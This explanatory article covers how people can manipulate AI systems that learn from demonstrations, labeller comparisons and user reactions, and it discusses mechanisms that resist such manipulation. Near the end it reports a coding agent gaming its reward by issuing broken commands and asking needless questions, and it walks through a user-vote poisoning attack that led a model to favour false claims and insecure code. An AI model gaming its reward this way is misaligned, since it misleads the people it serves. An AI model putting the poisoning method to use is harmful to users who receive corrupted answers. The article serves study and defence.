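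total payoff = α × (value of what the person does while demonstrating) + (1 − α) × (value of what the robot does afterwards).

α rises with the number of demonstrations a person gives and falls with the number of times the robot acts. If every action counts equally, a person who demonstrates a job once before the robot does it nine times has an α of 0.1.

The impossibility result requires α to be "sufficiently small". The demonstration itself then matters so little that it works almost like a ballot, and a method that doesn't use chance can be strategyproof only if one person decides or only two outcomes are possible. Fickinger and colleagues give no general figure for how small α must be, which depends on the robot's method and people's preferences. But α will be low for many useful robots. A robot that learns for one week and then works for ten years has an α of about 0.002, if each week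 matters equally.

### An attack in a gridworld

The theorem guarantees that an opportunity to manipulate exists, but it doesn't identify one. Fickinger and colleagues looked for one in a five-by-six gridworld, a simulated board on which a robot moves from square to square. Each demonstration lasted 40 steps. Squares differed in three features, and a person's preferences consisted of a weight on each feature.

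Two simulated people gave one demonstration each. The robot pooled the demonstrations, used maximum-entropy inference to fit a single reward function to both, and planned its route accordingly. The second person's weights were always 0.9, 1 and 0. The researchers calculated that person's best demonstration against two different partners:

| Partner's weights | Second person's best demonstration |
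|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | Honest: the route they would take for its own sake |
| 0, 0, 1 | Dishonest: a different route, chosen to influence the robot |

This is probably because the first partner wants something the second person values almost as much as their own favourite, so the compromise suits the second person. The other partner pulls the robot towards squares worth nothing to the second person, who therefore has more to gain by pulling it the other way.

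Maximum-entropy inference matches the average feature totals in the demonstrations, and an average rewards exaggeration. Suppose five colleagues each control the office heating for a day while a system watches, and the system will then hold the average temperature. Four of them set it to 18, 19, 20 and 21 degrees. The fifth wants 22. To get it, they have to set

5 × 22 − (18 + 19 + 20 + 21) = 32 degrees.

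The gridworld attack uses the same sum, with feature totals in place of temperatures. With two people, the target is twice the totals the manipulator wants the robot to have, minus the partner's totals. A computer then searches for a route that gets close to this target without giving up too much reward. In larger groups, often no one can reach the target in 40 steps, so one person can shift the robot's totals only part of the way toward the ones they want.

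The experiment shows that the temptation to manipulate can survive even when demonstrations have some value of their own. The evidence is limited, though, because the people were simulated, the computer found only an approximate best response, and the manipulator knew exactly what the partner had done. Real people seldom know that, although the colleague who likes warm offices needs only a rough idea of the others' tastes to know which way to exaggerate.

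In a follow-up paper later that year, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) consider the usual ways around Gibbard's result. One is to hope that a good lie will be too hard to compute. They show that a computer can find the demonstration that best achieves the manipulator's target in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets bigger. In the gridworld it took very little time.

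Economists also get around the theorem by assuming limits on what people want. If each colleague has one ideal temperature and likes others less the further they are from it, the system can hold the median ideal, here 20 degrees. The fifth colleague can't raise the median by setting 32 instead of 22. But Fickinger and colleagues argue that preferences about real tasks often don't fit this pattern. They also set aside another standard solution, charging people for the effects of their reports on others, because they don't want money to change hands between people and the AI.

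### What a lie costs the liar

One proposed solution relies on the fact that a false demonstration can be unpleasant or wasteful for the person who gives it. The colleague who sets the heating to 32 degrees, for example, has to spend a day in a very hot office. If giving a false demonstration is unpleasant or wasteful enough, people will prefer to be honest.

Suppose the flatmates vote by baking. Each bakes something for themselves and eats it, and the robot then bakes whatever most of them baked, with a coin toss if there is a tie. Two bake brownies and two bake carrot cake, as before. If the fifth flatmate honestly bakes apple pie, they get 0.6 from their own baking and can expect 0.2 from the robot's, so their payoff is

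0.6α + 0.2(1 − α) = 0.2 + 0.4α.

If they bake brownies, the robot does too, and they get 0.4 from each:

0.4α + 0.4(1 − α) = 0.4.

| α | Payoff from baking apple pie | Payoff from baking brownies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

The flatmate benefits from acting as if brownies were their favourite only when α is below one half. In that case they are manipulating the robot, because they gain from its mistake and wouldn't want to tell it that they prefer apple pie.

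People also have less reason to lie when they take more turns. In Fickinger and colleagues' first paper, each person takes several turns before the robot acts once, and the robot counts whatever a person chose most often as their vote. To fake a vote for brownies, the fifth flatmate would have to bake them in at least half of their turns, losing 0.2 each time. The robot's single action can't be worth more than 0.6 to them, so with more than six turns each, they would lose more by faking a vote than they could gain, whatever the others do. The drawback is that the robot isn't working for the group while people take their turns.

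Even when demonstrations count too little to rule out lying, they can make it rarer. The follow-up paper considers three voters and three options. Each voter's values for the options, a, b and c from best to worst, add up to 1. Lying can help a voter only if the other two split between that voter's second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth a third of a + b + c, or 1/3. Voting for the second choice makes it win, which is worth b. On paper, the voter therefore lies whenever b is above 1/3.

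If the voter's own action matters as much as the robot's, honesty is worth a + 1/3 and lying is worth 2b. Someone with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would lie when voting on paper, where lying is worth 0.4 and honesty 0.33, but not in a demonstration, where lying is worth 0.8 and honesty 0.83. If all combinations of values are equally likely, the share of voters who would ever have a reason to lie falls from one third to one ninth. The first paper gives the size of this fall as one ninth, but a direct calculation gives two ninths, which supports the follow-up.

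### Collegial mechanisms

Fickinger and colleagues call a method "collegial" if people get a large enough share of their reward from their own work. They replace α with β = α/(1 − α), which is the weight of the demonstration divided by the weight of the robot's action. When α is one half, β is 1.

People have no reason to lie if the least they could lose by lying is more than the most they could gain. Let g be the smallest gap in value between anyone's best action and a worse one, and let M be the most that any action can be worth. A person who lies loses at least β × g and gains at most M, so lying is never worthwhile if β is greater than M/g.

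If all five flatmates have values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 in some order, g is 0.2 and M is 0.6, so β must be above 3, which means an α above three quarters. An α of one half was enough in the example, but one above three quarters works however the others behave and whatever rule the robot uses. If the values were 0.51, 0.49 and 0, β would have to be above 25.5. People who hardly care which of two things they bake lose little by lying, even if their flatmates care a great deal which one the robot bakes.

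The published condition works for a single action but is too weak for longer tasks. M is the most that one step can be worth, while the robot's whole run may be worth many times that. Suppose a task has 40 steps, each worth either 0 or 1. M and g are then both 1, so a β of 2 should be enough. But by spoiling one step of their demonstration, a person might lose 2 and raise the value of the robot's run to them from 0 to 40. To rule this out, β would have to be above 40.

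In the gridworld, the second person became honest once β was above 100, and the total reward from the robot's route rose significantly. The figure of 100 can't be compared directly with the others, because the calculation weighed the demonstration's reward against distance from the feature target rather than the reward from the robot's route. Still, both the theory and the simulation suggest a trade-off, in that people are most likely to be honest when the robot adds little to what they already do for themselves.

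Fickinger and colleagues apply the idea to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and pranksters trained it in less than a day to mix racist comments into its tweets. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender. They are probably right about the racism, but people at work also write with their boss in mind, so Tay might have learned what employers like to read.

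In the model, people value a result equally whether they or the robot produce it. In practice, the burden of carrying out a demonstration can discourage sincere behaviour as well as lies. For example, a flatmate who loves apple pie but hates peeling apples will bake brownies, and the robot will wrongly infer that they prefer brownies, even though nobody tried to mislead it.

### Learning more than people's favourites

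Honest demonstrations may still not tell the robot enough. The guarantee applies to every rule, even one under which the robot ignores everybody. If people always do what they like best, the robot learns only their favourites. The two people who value the three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6) would never demonstrate the compromise, which both value at 0.4. The first paper proves that a robot can keep losing reward at a constant rate if it watches several perfectly rational people and then settles on an action, whereas with one such person it would copy that person's best action.

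The follow-up therefore proposes a mechanism that gets people to reveal their whole ranking. It works as follows:

1. Each person picks an action in each round. If they haven't picked it before, the robot lets it go ahead and they get the reward. If they have, they get nothing.
2. The robot gives each new pick 1 point in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on.
3. After each round, there is a small fixed chance that the robot stops and takes an action completely at random.
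4. If it hasn't stopped after as many rounds as there are actions, it draws its final action by lottery, with each action's chance proportional to its points.

People collect each reward only once, they prefer rewards sooner, and the process may stop early, so they have a reason to pick their favourite first, their second choice next, and so on. Fickinger and colleagues set the chance of stopping so that the robot reaches the lottery half the time. With three actions, the chance of stopping is about 21 per cent after each round.

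Suppose the flatmates who like brownies best put apple pie second, and those who like carrot cake best put brownies second. Brownies then get 3.5 points, carrot cake gets 3 and apple pie gets about 2.7. Including the times when it stops early, the robot has a 36 per cent chance of choosing brownies, 33 per cent for carrot cake and 31 per cent for apple pie. After three rounds, in which the flatmates bake fifteen times between them, the robot is only slightly more likely to choose the most popular option than if it picked at random.

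The mechanism does better when judged by its worst case. Fickinger and colleagues measure this by "distortion", which is the total reward from the best action divided by the total the robot achieves on average, under the preferences that make this ratio largest. They prove that distortion grows no faster than a constant times √(M log M), where M is now the number of actions. A robot that picked at random could have a distortion of M, for example if everyone valued only the same one action. With 100 actions, √(M log M) is about 21, although the constant could make the actual bound larger.

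This result is about long lists of actions. It doesn't mean that the robot improves over time, because the robot takes one final action and stops. Situations in the model don't change, so it doesn't cover tasks in which one step affects the next. The first paper also assumes that everyone's values add up to the same total, so someone with a nut allergy would have no more at stake in the choice of cake than someone with a mild preference.

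As written, the mechanism lets the fifth flatmate bake another apple pie in the third round instead of a carrot cake. They lose nothing, because carrot cake is worth 0 to them, and carrot cake gets a third of a point less. The designer could close this loophole by making everyone pick something new each round.

With that change, everyone hands out the same number of points. The lottery is then equivalent to drawing a person at random and choosing from their ranking with fixed odds, a method Gibbard showed to be strategyproof. The flatmates would have no reason to lie even if they just wrote their rankings on paper. The lottery in this mechanism is therefore enough to keep people honest, even if they don't value their own baking.

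### Later work on assistance games

Both were short workshop papers, and Fickinger and colleagues describe the problems they studied as fairly simple. As of October 2026, the collegial mechanism seems to have had no direct successor. Much of the later work on assistance games has involved only one person. The Minecraft assistant, for example, served a single player.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact many times. Here too, they share a reward. The person sees the state of the world, while the assistant sees only what the person does. The paper gives algorithms that eventually earn at least about 63 per cent of what the best joint plan would have earned, and proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

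*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) addresses the related problem of inferring people's rewards from how they play a game. It judges an inferred reward function by the quality of the decisions it leads to, even if it differs from the true one. By that standard, a flatmate who pretends to like brownies best does no harm if three others have already baked them, because the robot would have baked brownies anyway.

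## How labellers can distort training on comparisons

A labeller who picks the worse of two chatbot replies loses almost nothing, whereas a flatmate who bakes brownies to mislead the kitchen robot has to eat them. The labeller's comparisons therefore work much like votes. In RLHF, developers usually pool comparisons from many labellers to train one model that serves everybody, so each labeller has a small influence on what other people get, and some may try to increase it.

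### Averages and medians

Suppose three labellers disagree about how cautious a chatbot should be with medical questions. On a scale from 0 (it answers everything) to 1 (it always sends the user to a doctor), their ideal settings are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. Each wants the final setting as close as possible to their ideal. If they report honestly and the developer takes the average, the result is 0.43. If the third labeller reports 1 instead of 0.7, the average rises to 0.53, which is closer to that labeller's ideal.

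The first labeller has the same reason to report 0. The second, who wants 0.4, then has to report 0.2 to get it. With reports of 0, 0.2 and 1, the average is 0.4 and nobody can do better by changing their own report, but all three reports are false.

As with the office heating, taking the median instead removes the incentive to exaggerate. The median is 0.4 whether the third labeller reports 0.7 or 1.

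In RLHF, labellers usually pick between replies rather than report a number, so they exaggerate by picking the reply they prefer more consistently. Suppose three labellers honestly pick the more cautious reply 20, 40 and 70 per cent of the time. The pooled share is 43 per cent, and the Bradley-Terry model scores the cautious reply 0.27 below the other one. If the third labeller picks the cautious reply every time, the pooled share rises to 53 per cent and that reply scores 0.13 above the other. A developer who trains the language model to give the higher-scoring reply would then get the cautious reply instead of the other one.

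### Ranking a rival last

Labellers can also gain by lying about outputs that have no chance of winning. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell found in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that standard RLHF implicitly combines preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count. An and Du describe preference learning the same way in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026). Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues cite the implicit Borda count as a reason for labellers to misreport in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

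In a Borda count, an option gets a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. RLHF works similarly because an output's score depends on how often labellers prefer it to other outputs. If they compare every pair equally often, ranking the outputs by Bradley-Terry score gives the same order as ranking them by total wins.

Suppose five labellers compare three replies. Three of them rank A first, B second and C last. The other two rank B first, A second and C last. If those two pretend to think that C is better than A, the points change as follows:

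| Reply | Points if everyone is honest | Points if the two labellers lie |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

B now wins, although a majority still prefers A to both B and C in the reported comparisons. The lie works because a win against C counts as much as a win against a serious rival. If the developer had compared only A and B, the two labellers could not have made B win. The other three can retaliate by ranking B below C, which gives A 6 points, C 5 and B 4. A then wins again, but C, which everyone thinks is the worst reply, comes second.

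### A feature nobody cares about

Kleine Buening and colleagues study a setting with k labellers, each of whom compares n pairs of outputs that the developer chose in advance. Outputs have measurable features, such as friendliness, and each labeller has a private weight for each feature. An honest labeller answers according to the Bradley-Terry model with their true weights, while a strategic one may answer as if they had different weights. Labellers care about how the trained model behaves, and the developer wants the behaviour that labellers value most on average.

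A training method is strategyproof here if no labeller can expect to gain by using false weights, whatever the others report. It is ε-strategyproof if a labeller can gain at most a small amount, ε, by lying.

Suppose one labeller values only friendliness and another values only accuracy, both with a weight of 1. A balanced reply scores 0.5 on each feature, and a chatty reply scores 0.75 on friendliness and 0 on accuracy. The balanced reply is worth 1 in total and the chatty one 0.75, so a developer who adds up the estimated values picks the balanced one. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike accuracy as much as they like friendliness, the balanced reply appears to be worth nothing to them. Its apparent total falls to 0.5, and the developer picks the chatty reply. The first labeller gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

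Some developers might instead try to protect the labeller who fares worst. MaxMin-RLHF is a method with this aim, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie can defeat it, because a labeller who claims that a reply is worthless to them looks like the one who needs protecting.

One of their examples shows that a single labeller can ruin the result for everyone. In a simplified version, there are eleven labellers and the method allows weights of up to 10. Ten labellers put a weight of 1 on accuracy and ignore everything else, and the eleventh cares only about humour. One reply scores 0.99 on accuracy and 0 on everything else. The other is inaccurate, scores 0.01 on humour, and scores 1 on semicolon use, which nobody cares about.

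The accurate reply is worth 9.9 to the group and the other is worth almost nothing. Exaggerating a love of humour wouldn't help the eleventh labeller much, since even a weight of 10 would add only 0.1 to the second reply's total. Instead, they pick the reply with more semicolons almost every time, as if they put a weight of 10 on semicolons. The second reply now appears to be worth 10, so the developer chooses it, and the other ten labellers lose everything they wanted so that the eleventh can have a barely noticeable joke.

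This attack relies on the honest labellers having weights far below the maximum. If all ten had put a weight of 10 on accuracy, the accurate reply would have been worth 99 and the lie would have failed. A lower maximum would limit the damage, but it would give too little weight to people who honestly feel strongly. The eleventh labeller also has to know roughly what the others want and which replies the model could give. The example is a worst case for a method that estimates each labeller's weights separately and adds them up. Ordinary RLHF does not take into account who made each comparison.

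### When pooling keeps labellers honest

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion about ordinary pooling in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They also assume that people's preferences are weighted sums of features, and that the trained model will face the same mix of choices as the labellers did. Under these assumptions, the model affects people's welfare exactly as if it picked a labeller at random for each choice and copied their answer.

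A labeller's influence is therefore limited to their share of the comparisons. Suppose one of eleven labellers honestly picks the friendlier reply 73 per cent of the time. Picking it every time would raise the pooled share by only about 2.5 percentage points. A labeller who honestly picks it every time has no way to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof as honest labellers become fully consistent, because each comparison then amounts to a vote between two options.

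This seems to contradict the Borda example, in which the labellers were fully consistent and two of them still gained by lying. The results differ because the developer uses the model differently. If the trained model keeps making choices like those in the comparisons, the two labellers' lie makes it choose C over A more often, which they dislike. In the Borda example, the developer used the scores only once, to pick the best of three replies, so that error never affected them. Developers who train a model to produce the highest-scoring output are closer to the Borda case, where small exaggerations can have large effects.

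### The cost of ruling out lies

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method (one where no labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences) achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, where k is the number of labellers. They treat each output as a candidate and each labeller as a voter. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method must then either let one labeller always decide or allow at most two outputs to win.

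Suppose one of ten labellers decides the outcome and values output A at 1 and output B at 0.99, while the other nine value B at nearly 1 and A at nearly 0. The method chooses A, with a total value of about 1, although B's total would be nearly 10. If only two outputs can win, all ten labellers might want a third. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the loss would remain even if the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly. Kleine Buening and colleagues state the same bound for methods that use chance.

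With 1,000 labellers, the guarantee falls to a thousandth of the best possible welfare. But if labellers mostly agree, letting one of them decide loses very little welfare. So a developer can't tell from the guarantee how much welfare they would lose with the labellers they actually have.

### The pessimistic median

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeller's answers most probable. The method works as follows:

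1. It estimates each labeller's weights from that labeller's own comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, it marks out a region that very probably contains the weights the labeller was using. The region shrinks as the labeller makes more comparisons.
3. It picks a point from each labeller's region and takes the median weight for each feature separately. It does this for every possible combination of points, which gives a set of possible medians.
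4. It scores each way the model could behave by the least favourable medians in that set.
5. It chooses the behaviour with the highest score.

In the semicolon example, ten labellers put a weight of 0 on semicolons and one claims a weight of 10, so the median is 0. The median weight on accuracy is 1. If the estimates are good, the method picks the accurate reply despite the lie.

The method avoids the 1/k bound by assuming that the model can adjust each feature independently. For example, it can be as friendly as possible whether or not it is accurate. Each feature then becomes a separate vote on whether the model should have as much or as little of it as possible, and the sign of the median weight matches the majority's preference. Because each vote has only two options, labellers can't gain by voting for the one they don't want.

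The guarantee doesn't apply to many features of writing, because they can't be chosen independently. A reply that covers every exception can't also be very short, so a developer can't hold separate votes on thoroughness and brevity.

Even when the assumption holds, the method is only approximately strategyproof. With high probability, lying gains a labeller no more than

C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) ÷ n).

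Here d is the number of features, δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, and κ is larger when the labeller's comparisons give little information about some of the ways the model could behave. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per labeller halves the limit. C can be large, because it contains a factor that increases from about 5 to 150 as the highest possible reward increases from 1 to 5.

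Labellers still have some incentive to exaggerate because estimates contain errors. A labeller who slightly likes friendliness may worry that a few noisy answers will lead to an estimate that they dislike it, and can guard against this by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this kind of exaggeration is harmless because it makes the method less likely to reverse the labeller's preference.

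They also bound how far the result falls short of the best achievable welfare. One part of the shortfall shrinks as the number of labellers grows, but the other, which comes from estimation errors, increases in proportion to k/√n. To keep this second part constant while doubling the number of labellers, a developer needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that with enough labellers and comparisons, the method approaches the best possible result. Their proof relies on the median weight getting closer to the average as more labellers join. This happens when preferences are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose four of eleven labellers are blind and put a weight of 10 on describing images in words. The other seven find the descriptions slightly annoying and give them a weight of −1. The average weight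 is 3, so the group as a whole would benefit from descriptions. The median is −1, so the method removes them, and it would do the same with 1,100 labellers in the same proportions.

The four blind labellers were honest, but the method treats them just like the person who claimed to love semicolons. Labellers can lie about how strongly they prefer something, and using the median limits the effect of such lies by largely ignoring strength. But this also lets the majority outvote any minority whose members care much more than everyone else.

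### Paying for honesty

A developer can use payments to change what labellers gain from lying. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work that adapts Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments to training on several people's preferences. Each person pays whatever the others lose because of that person's report.

In the example with the balanced and chatty replies, suppose each unit of value is worth a unit of money. If the first labeller is honest, the developer picks the balanced reply. The second labeller would have chosen it anyway, so the first pays nothing and keeps a value of 0.5. If the first labeller lies, they get the chatty reply, which is worth 0.75 to them, but they pay 0.5 for the second labeller's loss, which leaves them with 0.25, less than they get by being honest.

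VCG payments give stronger preferences more weight, so the four blind labellers could win the vote on image descriptions. But the developer needs to know how much money each outcome is worth to people. Someone with little to spend may report a low value for something they badly need, and lose to a richer person who cares less. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that payments are often impractical, though a developer could perhaps deduct them from labellers' bonuses.

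Other schemes pay for answers that nobody can check. The simplest rewards a labeller for giving the same answer as another labeller. This discourages random clicking, but it also rewards guessing what most people think. If 80 per cent of labellers pick the friendlier reply, someone who prefers the other has a 20 per cent chance of a bonus for answering honestly and an 80 per cent chance for going along with the majority. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, tries to correct this by also asking people to predict others' answers. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, so a minority opinion can still earn a bonus.

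These bonuses work best on people who mainly want the money. A labeller who wants a chatbot to favour their political party may happily give up a few dollars for it.

### Weighting labellers by past accuracy

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a method without payments that gives more influence to labellers whose past answers proved accurate. In each round, labellers report how likely it is that one reply is better than another, and the developer takes a weighted average. After releasing the updated model, the developer learns from customers which reply they actually preferred. It records 1 if they preferred the first reply and 0 if they preferred the second, and updates each labeller's weight:

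new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error).

In this formula, α sets how quickly weights fall. Squared error encourages honesty because people minimise the error they expect by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that customers will prefer the first reply can expect an error of

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

if they report 0.7. If they report 1, they can expect an error of 0.3. With five labellers and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan would set α at about 0.12. If the labeller always had the same belief, exaggerating in every round would leave them with about a third of the weight they could expect from honesty.

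They prove that the developer's average error per round approaches that of the most accurate labeller as the number of rounds grows. The guarantee takes many rounds to become useful. With five labellers, it still allows the developer's average error to exceed the best labeller's by 0.27 after 100 weekly rounds, or nearly two years, whereas reporting 0.5 every time would give an error of only 0.25. After 10,000 rounds the permitted gap is about 0.03, although in simulations the method found the best labeller much sooner than the guarantee requires.

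The honesty result assumes that labellers want as much weight as possible across all rounds. A labeller who cares about what the model does might answer honestly for a year to gain weight, then lie about the one question that matters to them. The assumption also explains why Hao and Duan find that using the median doesn't keep labellers honest. If each labeller wants the developer to use their own number, the third labeller in the medical example should report a number close to 0.4, where the median is likely to be.

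The method also needs a correct answer to compare labellers' answers with. If customers' preferences provide it, a labeller whose honest tastes differ from most customers' loses weight in every round. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, largely avoid this problem by applying the method to questions of fact that sensors can settle later, such as whether a road is congested. They want to "discard those inaccurate ones with vanishing weights". This is reasonable for traffic reports, but a developer who did the same with questions about religion or humour would be discarding people for disagreeing with the majority.

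Some developers estimate labellers' reliability from how often they agree with each other, which requires no later check. Hao and Duan prove that strategic labellers can then gain influence by siding with the majority, even when the majority is wrong. An honest minority loses influence under this approach too, and its members have a reason to hide their views.

### Strategic labellers and attackers

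Strategic labellers want the model to suit them, so a developer can use a strategyproof method, which makes honesty the best way for them to get what they want. An attacker who only wants to damage the model has no such reason to be honest, and even their honest labels can do harm. If they want the chatbot to give dangerous medical advice, picking the most dangerous reply reports their preference honestly, and the method will count it like any other.

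Limiting how much any one person can change helps against attackers. The median does this, since one attacker among the eleven labellers can't change the median weight on accuracy. An attacker would need six of the eleven accounts, though one person might hold all six. Drawing a labeller at random for each reply is strategyproof, but it would let a single attacker decide roughly one reply in eleven.

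Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their work from research on corrupted data, which typically assumes that an adversary has tampered with only some of the comparisons. Strategic behaviour can easily break that assumption, because every labeller may exaggerate a little. In the medical example, all three reports were false once everyone behaved strategically, although nobody wanted to harm the chatbot.

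### Tests with real preferences

The strongest evidence on what strategyproof methods lose in practice comes from Wojtowicz and colleagues. They used people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems (moral dilemmas about whom to save) and chatbot replies. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators. The researchers estimated each person's weights from their choices, then calculated how much each person would gain or lose under several methods.

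One of these was random dictatorship, which works like drawing a flatmate's name from a hat. They prove that it can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare when a few people care intensely and most people mildly want the opposite. But it lost only a limited fraction of that welfare in the four datasets, because preferences there didn't have this pattern. In the kidney and food data, people disagreed mostly about how much things mattered and less about which option was better.

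Some annotators in the chatbot data did worse under random dictatorship than if the model had chosen between replies at random, which the average doesn't show. This also happened under ordinary RLHF and the method that maximised total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a developer can set a minimum for everyone's welfare, though this lowers the average somewhat. But the developer has to learn from people's reports who would fall below the minimum, so people would have a reason to exaggerate how badly a model serves them.

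The researchers treated people's recorded choices as honest in their calculations and didn't test whether annotators would change their answers to influence a model. Hao and Duan's 2024 simulations used randomly generated preferences instead of real labellers. The language model they tested in their 2026 paper was GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and is very small by current standards. The reports came from radio receivers judging whether a channel was in use. Kleine Buening and colleagues support their median method with mathematical proofs. None of this work shows how often real labellers lie to steer a large model, or whether any of these methods would stop them.

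There is some indirect evidence that labellers might exaggerate their preferences to influence training. Hao and Duan cite research in which many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, gave false answers to screening questions to get better-paid work. Those workers wanted money, whereas the people who rejected unfair offers in order to train an AI gave up small amounts of it. A developer could test for exaggeration more directly by asking labellers to compare replies on a divisive political question, and telling a randomly chosen half that their answers will train a chatbot that millions of people use. If that half picked their own side's replies more consistently than the other half did, the developer could estimate how much labellers exaggerate.

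## What happens when language models learn from their users' reactions

Some developers train models on users' reactions, such as pressing thumbs up or rephrasing a question, as well as on labellers' comparisons. Unlike labellers, who know that their comparisons will train a model, users usually have something else in mind when they react. Their reactions can still change the model, and users sometimes change it on purpose. A model trained to get good reactions may also learn to get them by flattering or misleading people.

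### From a reaction to a changed model

The loop runs as follows:

1. A user reacts to a reply, and the product records the reaction along with the conversation.
2. The developer turns the reaction into a number, such as 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down.
3. The developer trains the model to produce more replies like those with high numbers.
4. The developer releases the new version, and users' reactions to it provide data for the next round.

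For the third step, a developer can train the model directly on the replies that users voted on, or train a second model to predict how users will react and use its predictions to score replies that no user has seen. A developer can also use reactions without training on them. In an A/B test, the developer gives two versions of a model to different groups of users and can then release the one that gets better reactions.

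Direct training on votes needs a different method from the Bradley-Terry model, because a user who presses thumbs up has usually seen only one reply. One method for single votes is Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). For each reply, it calculates

r = ln(probability of the reply under the new model ÷ its probability under the old model).

It then adjusts the new model to make these losses as small as possible on average:

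loss for a thumbs up = 1 − σ(β × (r − z))

loss for a thumbs down = 1 − σ(β × (z − r)).

σ(x) is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. β sets how sharply the loss responds to r, and z measures how far the new model has moved from the old one overall. The formula has no term for who voted or why. If β is 1 and z is 0, upvoted and downvoted replies both start with a loss of 1/2. Doubling the probability of an upvoted reply lowers its loss to 1/3, as does halving the probability of a downvoted one.

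### Which reactions developers use

In 2025, OpenAI said it had added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training. It also ran small A/B tests of promising new versions, and judged them by these ratings, by which of two replies users preferred, and by how much people used the product.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained small models to predict five user reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" emoji, a thumbs up, a thumbs down and written feedback. It used only the predictions for continuing and for thumbs up, and only to help choose training examples. The main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators.

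Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, relies on reactions more directly. Its Tab feature suggests edits to a programmer's code, and Cursor bases the reward on whether the programmer accepts the suggestion. The training method requires reactions to the current version of the model, so the company has to release new versions quickly. For Composer, its coding agent, Cursor collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from user interactions in each cycle, converts them into rewards and produces a new version every five hours.

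The conversion can be crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of this loop that counts a suggestion as accepted if the programmer presses Tab, and as rejected if they make another edit or don't press Tab within ten seconds. It therefore records a rejection even when the programmer has only looked away to answer the phone.

Cursor reported that its real-time reinforcement learning loop improved Composer. According to a summary in daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the agent's edits stayed in people's code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. But the model found ways to exploit the reward. It learned to issue broken commands to avoid negative scores, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, since programmers can't reject an edit it hasn't made.

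### What one user's votes can do

Developers have often assumed that one user's votes have little effect among everyone else's. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested this by simulating a malicious user who can choose what to ask and how to vote, but can't write the model's replies or directly change its training data. The user writes prompts that sometimes produce a false or harmful answer, and votes for that answer when it appears. The researchers used KTO to train a model on these votes mixed with ordinary feedback, then asked it about the same subjects in the way any other user might.

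Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small model that anyone can download, and 2,000 training examples, of which 200 were malicious. The results depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions:

| What the votes promoted | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about an invented animal | Rose from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack | Little or no effect |
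| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 81% | Little or no effect |
| Code with a security flaw | Rose to 53% | Rose to 60% |

The figures are the share of answers that contained the false claim or the flaw. Open-ended questions are closer to how people use chatbots, so the result for code is the most worrying. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do, such as writing careless code, is easier than making it replace a fact. Even when they increased the training set to 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, the attack affected only 16 per cent of open-ended answers.

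The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share of the data. In the test with financial news, 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false news 73 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the malicious votes all push the model in the same direction, and ordinary feedback, which is mostly about other things, doesn't cancel them out.

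The reassuring result about pooled labellers doesn't apply here, because it assumed everyone was judging the same mix of choices. Hardly anyone else votes on replies about an invented animal, so an attacker who casts 1 per cent of all votes may cast nearly all of those on that subject.

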